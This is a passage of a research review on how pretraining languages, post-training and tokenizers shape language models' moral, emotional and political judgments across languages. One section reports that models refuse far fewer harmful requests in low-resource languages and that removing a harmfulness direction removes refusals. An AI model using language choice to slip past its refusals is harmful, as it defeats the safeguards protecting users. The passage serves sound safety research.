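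The one-way transfer is partly a result of how Xu and colleagues defined transfer. They count a direction as transferring if it sorts texts in the second language at least as well as that language's own direction. When a language has little training text, its own direction is often poor, so the English one can easily match it. They report, however, that differences in accuracy do not fully explain the pattern. The three model families also differ in tokenizers and post-training, so the comparison suggests that the language mix matters but does not isolate its effect.

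These results don't show that a model holds the same values in every language. The labels came from English datasets, so a direction that works in Tamil shows that the model can distinguish, in Tamil, what English-speaking annotators called right from what they called wrong. A model could also use the same direction from acceptable to wrong in English and Chinese, yet represent the parents' demand for a paternity test as acceptable in one language and wrong in the other.

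### Emotions

Models also have internal representations of emotions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found them in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Studies that compare emotions across languages report very different figures, largely because they measured different things.

#### A cosine of 0.95 for a task

*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest similarity. The researchers gave models sentences in English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and asked which emotions each expressed. From prompts with five solved examples, they extracted a function vector, which contains some of the model's information about the task. They did this by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of the model that move information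 between tokens, and adding the averages together. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it do the task without examples.

The vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. They were also largely interchangeable. Without a vector, Qwen scored 16.9 out of 100 on German sentences. The German vector raised this to 41.9 and the English one to 44.1.

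The high cosines show that the model represents the task similarly in each language, not that it understands the emotions equally well. The German prompts that Xue and colleagues print have English instructions and emotion labels, and end with the English word "Answer". They recorded activations at the last token, where the wording is the same in every prompt, and did not subtract what the prompts had in common. A large shared part can hide a complete difference in the rest. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, which drops to 0 without the shared 10.

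Some of the improvement may also come from the vectors getting the model to answer in the right form. Xue and colleagues made one version of the task harder by adding irrelevant lists of colours and countries to the prompt. In their examples, the model answered "yellow" or "The man" without a vector, and "fear" or "anger" with one. They did not compare these vectors with one for an unrelated task, such as naming capital cities. If that vector also had a cosine of 0.9 with the emotion vectors, we could learn little about emotion from the similarity.

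*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses a method better suited to the question. The researchers compute an average activation for each of six emotions, subtract the average over all six, and remove what also appears in neutral material. This leaves what distinguishes one emotion from another, such as fear from anger. The study compares stories and images rather than languages, but the same subtraction would work for German and Chinese.

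#### Lower similarity for pleasant and unpleasant

In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a contrast between emotions. They wrote nine short stories, one for each of eight emotions and one neutral, had a model paraphrase each 50 times, and averaged the activations for each story. They took the direction along which the nine averages differed most as the axis for valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The English and Spanish axes had a cosine of 0.47, the Spanish and French 0.46, and the English and French only 0.16.

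A shortage of training text probably doesn't explain the low French figure, since French and Spanish both have plenty. Chance may explain part of it, because each axis is calculated from only nine averages. The largest difference might be between pleasant and unpleasant stories in one language, and between calm and intense ones in another. Radwan and colleagues also measured activations in the second-to-last layer, where the model has probably begun to return to the output language, so the middle layers might show more agreement.

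The choice of model also mattered. In Qwen3-4B, axes built from Japanese, Arabic and Russian stories sorted English film reviews into positive and negative no better than chance. In mT0, a model designed for many languages, the same method worked in all three languages and did better than in English. The failure therefore came from combining this method with Qwen3-4B, not from a loss of emotion in the translated stories.

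Neither study covers the emotions most likely to matter here. The task that Xue and colleagues used includes joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust, but not shame, guilt or pride. A valence axis would place shame and guilt close together because both are unpleasant, even though guilt is mainly about what a person did and shame is mainly about how others see them.

#### Emotion in speech

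Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked at individual neurons, the single units inside a layer. They tested four models that take speech as input. In each of eight languages they selected the 0.5 per cent of neurons that responded most selectively to one emotion, then measured the overlap between languages:

overlap = neurons selected in both languages ÷ neurons selected in either

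Most overlaps were below 0.10. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.10 means that they share about 18 per cent of their neurons, compared with about 0.5 per cent for two random selections of this size.

Among the most selective neurons, the share of emotion-related variation that was the same in every language ranged from 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to 0.59 in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Zhao and colleagues then combined evidence from all eight languages to find neurons that responded to the same emotion across them. Switching these neurons off made the models worse at recognising that emotion in particular, including in French, German, Persian and Russian, which played no part in finding the neurons. In all four models, this had a larger effect in the new languages than switching off neurons chosen from any single language, though only barely in MiniCPM-o-4.5.

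Fragmented spelling cannot explain the part that differs between languages, because speech does not pass through the text tokenizer. Differences in the recordings might explain it. Zhao and colleagues had only one collection per language, some with acted speech and others with natural speech, and whether the speech was acted or natural predicted similarity at least as well as language family did. Using both kinds of recording in the same language would help separate the effect of recording type from that of language.

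#### Pride, shame and culture

Earlier tests of culture-specific emotion relied on what models wrote. According to *CULEMO* (2025), a benchmark paper on emotions across cultures, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about pride and shame in the United States and Japan. GPT-3.5 showed limited knowledge of the cultural norms.

Newer models still confuse some of these emotions. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) tested six models, each playing 15 characters who interpreted events. The models often swapped shame and guilt for events from China. Their F1 scores for shame over the whole test ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. In one event, someone was assaulted on a bus and nobody helped. The correct label was anger, but the models' characters chose fear, sadness or shame. The distinction is partly moral, because anger involves blaming the attacker and the bystanders, while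 shame directs attention to the victim.

In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a model playing a Chinese person responded with shame to a heated discussion with a spouse about their new house, explaining that it valued harmony. This may be closer to a stereotype than to what most Chinese people would feel. Both studies changed the character's background rather than the language of the prompt, so they show what models associate with a culture but not whether a prompt in Chinese has the same effect.

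### Why answers differ when the direction is shared

The best evidence on this question comes from harmful requests, because refusals are easier to measure than moral views. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large web archive. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text and 43.9 per cent in the six with the least, which include Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. In those six, they refused 9.8 per cent of harmless requests, so they were not refusing at random.

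Aziz and colleagues extracted one harmfulness direction from the ten languages with the most text. Removing it from the models' activations in those languages eliminated most refusals, which shows that the models use it. The same direction also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, with an AUC above 0.85 for most languages. AUC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

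However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. Suppose the model in the invented example above refuses any request that scores above 6. It would refuse the average harmful request in English, which scores 7.8, but answer the one in language B, which scores 5.2, even though it separates harmful from harmless requests in both languages. Strengthening the direction restored many of the missing refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it.

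#### Harder comparisons

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the test was too easy. A model could use topic and vocabulary to separate an instruction for making a weapon from a request for a recipe, without recognising harm. Their prompts include harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as the programming question "How do I kill a Python process?"

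They trained a classifier on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to nine other languages:

| | English | French | Hindi | Telugu | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, easy comparison | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUC, hard comparison | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.791 | 0.786 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the classifier did little better than guessing on the hard comparison. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. The tokenizer alone cannot explain these results, because Qwen splits Hindi into about as many tokens as Amharic, yet the classifier's performance dropped far less in Hindi.

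Translation errors remain a serious possibility. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a fairly small model, then translated them back into English and compared the letters with the original. Telugu and Vietnamese scored almost the same on this check, but Telugu's AUC fell about ten times as far. They take this as evidence against poor translation. But a single word may determine whether a request is harmful, and losing it would barely change a score based on all the letters. The easy and hard comparisons also used different harmful prompts, so they differed in more than the look-alikes.

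The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A model may have enough information in Amharic to distinguish a request about bombs from one about breakfast, but too little to distinguish a figurative "kill" from a literal one. Lowering the threshold for blocking requests would fix the first kind of failure. With the second kind, it would also block harmless requests, because the model gives figurative and literal uses similar scores.

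*Minionese* (2026) also finds that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly in languages with less training text, and that later layers do not restore the separation. This suggests the loss begins in early layers, which is consistent with either fragmented words or too little training text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares literal translations with prompts adapted to local culture. Within a language, the two versions produced similar activations, but both were only weakly related to the English directions for harm. Literal wording is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the weak relationship.

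#### Differences that arise late

A model may also represent a request equally well in two languages and differ only in how it turns that representation into an answer. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited by Balani and Panda, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Aziz and colleagues strengthened the harmfulness direction and still did not get refusals for some requests, which suggests that a weak harmfulness signal is not the only problem.

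To find where moral verdicts begin to differ between languages, researchers could run a story in English, save the activations from a middle layer and insert them while the model processes the Chinese version. If the verdict then matched the English one, the difference would have arisen before that layer; if not, it would have arisen later. At least some of the difference probably arises late, because Li and colleagues changed verdicts by changing only the language of the written reasoning.

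## What the mix of pretraining languages changes

Researchers can use activations to study how a finished model processes a story, but not to identify which training text led it to process the story that way. The claim that the language mix shapes a model's morals could refer to the amount of text in each language, the content of that text, or the balance between languages, and each interpretation leads to different predictions.

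If the amount of pretraining text in a language matters, it matters by changing how well the model understands that language. A model trained on little Amharic should then misjudge Amharic stories, but its errors should not lean in a consistent moral direction, and training on more Amharic text of almost any kind should reduce them.

If the content of the pretraining text matters, a model picks up the values people express in each language. Its judgments should then differ most between languages on topics where the texts differ most, and replacing its Chinese text with the same amount of different Chinese text should change its judgments in Chinese.

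If each language's share of the pretraining data matters, the values in the largest language's text shape the model's moral judgments in all the others. Adding English text and leaving the Chinese text unchanged should then move the model's judgments in Chinese towards those it makes in English. This effect would counteract differences in content between the languages' texts, so similar judgments in two languages could mean that the texts express similar values or that the English text has overridden the rest.

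Developers rarely change only one of these. For instance, the sampling formula that evens out a language mix raises a small language's share mostly by repeating its text, which changes the balance but adds no new content.

### Comparing models that already exist

The earliest comparisons used models that developers had trained for other purposes. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) compared the multilingual model XLM-R with five models each trained on a single language. All of these are encoders, an older type of model that turns sentences into lists of numbers rather than writing replies, so the researchers could not ask them for a moral verdict.

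They used a method called MoralDirection, which Schramowski and colleagues had developed for English. It puts verbs with clearly good or bad connotations into ten questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and averages the model's numbers for each verb over the ten questions. Since only the verb changes, the line along which these averages vary most should run from bad to good. Any other phrase then gets a score:

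moral score = position along that line ÷ a constant that puts the original verbs between −1 and 1

Hämmerl and colleagues translated the verbs and questions, then correlated the models' scores with ratings that online workers had given for the English study.

| | English | German | Chinese | Arabic | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Single-language model | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

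XLM-R matched people least well in Arabic and Czech, the two languages with the least text in its training data (5.4 and 4.4 gigabytes). This suggests that the amount of text matters, but results from the single-language models only partly support that. The Czech model, trained on 80 gigabytes, matched people better than XLM-R did, but the Arabic model, trained on 24 gigabytes, did not. The raters did not include a separate group of Arabic speakers, so the lower score in Arabic might also reflect a real difference in values.

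The same data provide a rough test of whether English dominates a multilingual model. If it does, the languages should correlate more strongly with one another inside XLM-R than across five separate models. Averaged over all ten pairs of languages, the correlation is about 0.9 in both cases. The correlation with English was higher in XLM-R for German (0.95, compared with 0.89 in the separate models) and Chinese (0.94, compared with 0.91), but it was the same for Arabic and slightly lower for Czech. The test is imperfect because Hämmerl and colleagues had to give every model extra training on translations of the same English sentences, which probably made the separate models more alike.

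Some of XLM-R's apparent moral judgments were language errors. It gave the German phrase *Pures Gift* ("pure poison") a positive score of 0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift". It scored "I'll strangle you!" at 0.90 in German and −0.62 in English. The German model scored both German phrases as bad. Someone who saw only XLM-R's scores might mistake these errors for unusual moral values in German.

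AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tested chat models rather than encoders in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They matched 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans from the World Values Survey on age, sex, class, education and marital status. Each model answered 30 questions as each of these people, in both English and Arabic. An answer scored 100 if it was the same as the real person's, with partial credit for a nearby answer on a scale. The researchers left out questions on which the matched Egyptian and American had agreed.

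The most useful comparison is between Llama 2, which Meta trained mainly on English, and AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 that other developers trained further on Arabic and English text.

| | Egyptians, Arabic prompt | Egyptians, English prompt | Americans, English prompt | Americans, Arabic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| AceGPT | 49.5 | 46.2 | 54.6 | 51.1 |

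In Arabic, AceGPT's answers matched Egyptians' answers nearly five points better than Llama 2's did. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn culture from their training text. But Llama 2 was weak in Arabic, so AceGPT may have matched better only because it understood the questions better. In English, which both models handle well, AceGPT matched Egyptians slightly less well than Llama 2 on the same score, but about three points better on a stricter score that gave no partial credit.

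The bigger change was the loss of nine to eleven points with Americans. Some of that loss is probably noise, because AceGPT also became less consistent. When the researchers reworded a question in English, it scored 62 out of 100 for consistency, against 79 for Llama 2.

mT0, a model with a more even language mix, should have favoured Americans less if balance decides whose values dominate. It did match them less well than Llama 2 (55.5 against 63.1, averaged over both prompt languages), but it matched Egyptians no better (45.9 against 46.3). All of these models are now obsolete, and like the model families that Xu and colleagues compared, they differ in more than their language mix.

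### Moral concepts before and after post-training

Comparing a pretrained model with its finished version removes many of these differences, because they share a tokenizer, a design and all their pretraining text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven such pairs of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

They extracted a direction for each of the five moral foundations by contrasting about 200 short scenarios with scenarios about other foundations or social conventions. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about loyalty, for example, scored higher on the loyalty direction.

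All five foundations were separable in all seven pretrained models, though often only modestly, with average gaps between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. The reported AUC was above 0.55 in every case, where guessing would give 0.5. Each gap comes from the layer where it was largest for that model and foundation, which makes the gaps look somewhat bigger.

Post-training changed this structure differently depending on the developer. It increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for purity in Mistral-7B, and reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also changed how much the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted when Yu and colleagues artificially strengthened a direction. The shift more than tripled in Llama-3.1-8B, but fell to between a quarter and a half of its pretrained size in the Qwen models.

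The experiment used English scenarios and English posts, so it reveals little about other languages. During pretraining, a model could learn to distinguish loyalty from fairness in English but not in Swahili. Distinguishing the two is also different from preferring one. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training and found that the first stage, in which a model imitates example answers, generally sets the values it expresses. Later training on people's preferences rarely changes them. A model may therefore get its moral concepts from pretraining and many of its stated opinions from post-training.

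### State media in the training text

The best evidence that content matters comes from politics. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*) whether governments that control the press also unintentionally influence chatbots through the chatbots' training text.

The researchers began with two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that follow scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part and some 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders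 or institutions, between 3 and 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

Companies do not publish the training data of commercial chatbots, so the researchers tested what these models had memorized. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

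#### Adding the text to a model

Neither result shows that the text changes a model's answers. Farid and colleagues faced the same limit when they traced OLMo-2's answers to matching documents. Waight and colleagues went further and added such text to the training of Llama 2 13B. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy the same English post-training.

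After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two collections had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on web pages answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

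All three copies were trained on the same number of documents in the same language with the same tokenizer, so differences between them come mostly from what the documents contain. Comparing finished models cannot establish this. The experiment only approximates real pretraining, however, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese, and text added at the end of training may have more influence than the same text scattered among trillions of tokens.

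The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, less to Korean, and to some extent to English. Waight and colleagues link this order to the number of tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. If they are right, a tokenizer could affect which languages influence one another. But Japanese also shares many written words with Chinese, and those words would carry associations between the two languages under any tokenizer that kept them intact.

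#### The same question in Chinese and English

With commercial models, the researchers could change only the language of the question. They asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese leaders and institutions in both languages, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose the answer more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer to the question in Chinese 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version about half the time, so answers in Chinese were not more positive in general.

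Poor comprehension is an unlikely cause, because larger models showed a bigger difference. With a language model as judge, the figure rose from 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, and from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The difference also appeared when the researchers used questions from real users.

Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China than English speakers even without state control, so Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more often a model's answer in the local language was more favourable to those in power than its answer in English. Good Authority, a politics site, describes the same result for a newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries.

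Galton's problem arises here too, because the sample includes Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, which share a region, a Soviet past and tight control of the press. Their languages also have relatively little text on the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supplies up to 17.8 per cent of the web data in some low-resource languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. Languages with less text may therefore also differ in content, and that difference could explain a correlation between verdicts and the amount of text.

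These experiments measure how favourably models describe governments, not how they judge family quarrels. The results make it more plausible that Chinese writing about parents and sons could affect the paternity-test verdict, but Waight and colleagues didn't test that. State media is unusually repetitive, and they suspect that its consistent wording makes it easy for a model to learn. Ordinary people's views about family duty, by contrast, are scattered over millions of pages and contradict one another.

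### Training models that differ only in their languages

The cleanest test of the language mix is to train several models from scratch with the same tokenizer and design, varying only the languages. Foroutan and colleagues did this with models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, using text in 30 languages and raising the share of English from 0 to 100 per cent.

The researchers ran the experiment in two ways. In the first, they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less of everything else. Prediction in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40 per cent of the text, then got worse. In the second, they kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English to it. Even when English made up 60 per cent of the text, for a total of 225 billion tokens, prediction in the other languages was largely unaffected.

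In the second version, the other languages' combined share fell from 100 to 40 per cent, but the models were trained on as much text in them as before and predicted it about equally well. A model's competence in a language therefore depends less on the language's share of the mix than on the amount of training text in that language. Text in other languages can also help. For Slavic languages with little text, a mix that included both English and Russian gave the best results.

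These experiments measured prediction error and scores on standard benchmarks, so their results may not apply to values. For example, training on another 135 billion tokens of English might leave a model's Polish grammar intact but could still change its answers in Polish about caring for ailing parents.

#### A second language and the meaning of English words

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) came closer to studying values in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and the rest on English plus one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. They then measured where 1,000 English words and phrases lay between 50 pairs of opposites inside each model, including duty and freedom, honour and shame, and obedience and autonomy. In their example, a second language might move "wedding dress" from white towards red.

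Two models never arrange their numbers in the same way, even when both learn the same language. The researchers therefore rotated one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common words, and tested only words outside that set. They also subtracted the ordinary variation between training runs:

effect of the second language = disagreement between the bilingual and English-only models − average disagreement between English-only models with different random starting points

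The effect was positive in all 32 comparisons, including those where both models had read the same English documents and those where they had read the same total amount of text. The median effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.53, depending on which the researchers held constant. English-only models disagreed with one another by 2.3 to 3.2 on the same scale, so a second language added only about 7 to 17 per cent to the disagreement from chance alone. The 32 comparisons also reuse the same few English-only models, and each bilingual condition had only one random starting point.

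The models' representations of moral and cultural words did not change more than those of other words. The average effect was 0.39 for the main set, which covers values, religion, family and food, and 0.48 for 100 everyday physical words, such as parts of the body. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore describe a general change in how the models represent English, not a specifically cultural one. They did not test whether this change affects what the models write. The mix of sources, such as subtitles and children's books, also varied between languages, so some of the effect may come from the kind of text rather than the language.

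Other controlled experiments test language learning. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) includes small models trained on two languages in splits from 90–10 to 10–90, and *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) varies the amount and order of each language to study grammar. None of these experiments scores moral verdicts or the emotional tone of answers, and published experiments that do are hard to find. The claim that a language's share of pretraining determines whose values a model expresses therefore has no direct experimental support.

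Such an experiment could use an existing design. Researchers could give moral dilemmas to models like those of Foroutan and colleagues, with the amount of Polish fixed and the amount of English rising, and see whether their verdicts in Polish changed. To separate the effect of content from that of language, they could train one model on Chinese web pages and another on an equal amount of English web text translated into Chinese. Small models often can't discuss a dilemma sensibly, but researchers could compare the probabilities each model assigns to "she was right" and "she was wrong" as the next words of a story.

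### Why uneven post-training can look the same

Languages with little pretraining text usually have few post-training examples as well, so either shortage could explain why a model's verdicts drift from the English ones as a language gets rarer. Suppose that a pretrained model condemns the narrator in 60 per cent of stories in every language. Post-training, mostly in English, then teaches it to be more lenient, and the lesson carries over only partly to other languages. The figures are invented:

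| | English | Spanish | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemned before post-training (%) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of the lesson that carries over (%) | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Condemned after post-training (%) | 40 | 42 | 54 |

After pretraining, the model gave the same verdicts in all three languages, but the finished model is 14 points harsher in Amharic than in English. A researcher who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that Amharic text had taught the model stricter values. Pretraining still matters here, because a model trained on more Amharic might have transferred more of what it learned in post-training to that language. Either more Amharic pretraining text or some Amharic post-training examples could close the gap, so closing it would not show what caused it.

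A model's opinions seem to carry over almost entirely between Western European languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, asked chat models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The six models that gave reliable answers expressed much the same opinions in all five languages. One exception was environmental protection, which they supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

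Similar opinions could have been a coincidence, so the researchers trained two of the models to lean further left or right, using only English party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages. English post-training can therefore make a model's opinions more alike across languages it knows well, whereas the invented example shows the opposite for Amharic.

The evidence beyond Western Europe is mixed. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025), cited by Weeber and colleagues, trained models in English to be less biased. The training also reduced bias in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones. Refusals seem to carry over less well, since Aziz and colleagues found that they fall sharply in low-resource languages. A model may need only a rough understanding of a sentence to agree with it, but a finer one to recognise a harmful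 request.

Post-training doesn't erase all the effects of pretraining. The copies of Llama 2 trained on different Chinese documents all had the same English post-training, yet their answers about China still differed. Some differences between languages could therefore survive from pretraining even if post-training were uniform.

If a gap between languages appears in the finished model but not in its pretrained version, it must have arisen during post-training. Pretrained models tend to continue a question instead of answering it, so comparing the two versions requires a test that works on both. The activation measurements of Yu and colleagues do, and all seven of their model pairs are public. Repeating those measurements in Hindi or Swahili would be a relatively easy first step.

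## Experiments that change only the tokenizer

A tokenizer encodes no moral views, so it could change a model's moral verdicts only indirectly, by affecting how well the model learns or understands a language. For example, a model may fail to assemble the meaning of a word that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. Some tokens appear so rarely in training that the model barely learns them. Developers usually set the length of a training run in tokens, so if a tokenizer needs more tokens for the same text, the model trains on less text. More tokens also make the input longer, which may make it harder to process.

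Any of these could weaken the model's grasp of a story, which might then change its verdict. Researchers have tested parts of this chain by changing the tokenizer while keeping as much else as possible the same.

| Possible step | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Splitting words into more pieces, or in worse places, makes them harder to understand | Yes, with mixed results for the number of pieces |
| The model learns rare tokens poorly | Indirectly |
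| The model reads less text in training and learns less | Yes |
| Longer inputs are harder to process | Partly |
| A weaker grasp of a story changes the moral verdict | No |

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each. The models had the same design, mix of text and starting values, but each used a different existing tokenizer, such as that of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 or Qwen3. English made up 40 per cent of the training tokens, and Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish made up 15 per cent each.

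Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens. That was 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5, whose tokens are single bytes, and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's tokenizer. The researchers therefore retrained four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected how well a model answered ordinary questions, but it did not explain how well the model handled altered wording.

Coping with altered wording was the main subject of the study. The team chose 40 simple questions that almost all the models could answer, such as naming the capital of France, and native speakers translated them. The speakers then changed the questions in ways that real users might, for example by typing Turkish on an English keyboard, writing Chinese in Latin letters or adding typos. The score is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

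relative drop = (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the altered version) ÷ accuracy on the original

The models lost 15 per cent of their accuracy in English and 21 per cent in the other languages when the text contained typos and similar noise. One misplaced space in the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("day count") made one tokenizer produce the piece *ay*, which by itself means "moon" or "month". Larger models did only slightly better. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average drop over all kinds of alteration was 26 per cent at 300 million parameters and 22 per cent at seven billion.

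Neither fertility nor vocabulary size explained the differences between tokenizers. TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, 17 per cent, with only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text. ByT5 splits text more finely than any of the others and still did better than nine of them. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more, because TokenMonster tends to split a word the same way whether or not it has a capital letter or a space before it. But TokenMonster's model was less accurate on the unaltered questions.

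### Which languages depend most on the tokenizer

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran a much larger experiment, with 123 models and 54 tokenizers. The models in the main comparison had 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in 31 languages. All the tokenizers had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens.

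The main measure was bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts a text:

bits per byte = (sum over all tokens of −log₂ of the probability the model gave that token) ÷ (number of bytes in the text)

A token counts as one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half and as three bits if the model gave it one eighth, so lower scores are better. Changing the tokenizer changes the number of tokens in a text but not the number of bytes, so many researchers have treated bits per byte as a fair way to compare models with different tokenizers.

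In all 31 languages, switching tokenizers changed the score more than retraining with a different random start did. No tokenizer was best in every language, and 16 of the 54 came first in at least one. Scores tended to vary more between tokenizers in languages with less training text. The correlation between a language's share of the text and the spread of its scores was −0.52, or −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which put no spaces between words. Chinese was the main exception, with the sixth-largest share of the text and the widest spread. The writing system may explain some of this pattern, because it is correlated with the amount of text in these 31 languages.

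#### More tokens for Tamil, worse Tamil

Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training text made the model's predictions worse in all 31 cases. But Meister and colleagues found that giving low-resource languages a larger share of that text made results for those languages worse, even though it should give them more tokens of their own.

The researchers first gave 30 languages equal shares of the tokenizer's training text, using five different tokenizer designs. In all five, predictions got worse on average for the 15 languages that had started with the smallest shares. They then reversed the shares, so that the languages with the least pretraining text got the most tokenizer text. Tamil received the largest share, and its score worsened the most, by 0.267 bits per byte. Most Tamil characters take three bytes, so this is about 0.8 bits per character, which means the model gave the correct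 character, on average, a little under 60 per cent of its earlier probability.

The researchers suspect that the models had too little text to learn the extra tokens. Suppose a model reads a million Tamil words in training. If the tokenizer has 2,000 Tamil tokens and uses three per word, each token occurs 1,500 times on average. If it has 20,000 Tamil tokens and uses 1.5 per word, each occurs only 75 times on average, so the model has far fewer examples from which to learn each token.

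A further test fits this explanation. The models in the main experiment went through their training text two or three times. When the team used enough text to avoid repetition, Tamil's score worsened by only 0.14, and the declines were no longer concentrated in the languages with the least text. A developer who lowers a language's tokenization premium without adding text in it may therefore make the model worse at that language.

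Some of the benefit that researchers have credited to efficient tokenizers may come from training on more text. Within a language, tokenizers that fit more text into each token were associated with better predictions. After Meister and colleagues adjusted for how much text each model was trained on, this association was statistically significant under only one of four methods.

### What bits per byte misses

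Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, showed that bits per byte favours some tokenizers before any learning has happened. They used untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, such a model spends log₂ *V* bits on each one, and its score is:

bits per byte of an untrained model = tokens per byte × log₂ *V*

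If an untrained model treats every token as equally likely, its score in bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte times the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. Lower is better. With a vocabulary of 256 single bytes, the score is 1 × 8 = 8. With 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each, it is ¼ × 16 = 4. The second model scores better because its tokenizer already contains common strings, which makes ordinary text more likely than gibberish. The size of this advantage also depends on the language. Untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens for English, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

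This criticism does not explain the Tamil result. Giving Tamil more tokens in a vocabulary of the same size lowers the number of tokens per byte, so an untrained model's score in Tamil should improve, but the trained model's score got worse.

A lower bits-per-byte score also doesn't guarantee better answers. Across models with 85 different tokenizers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the correlation between bits per byte and results on four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. If lower bits per byte reliably meant better answers, the correlations would be close to −1.

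#### Format, decision and rendering

They explain the weak link by splitting the cost of a correct answer into three parts:

bits for the correct answer = format + decision + rendering

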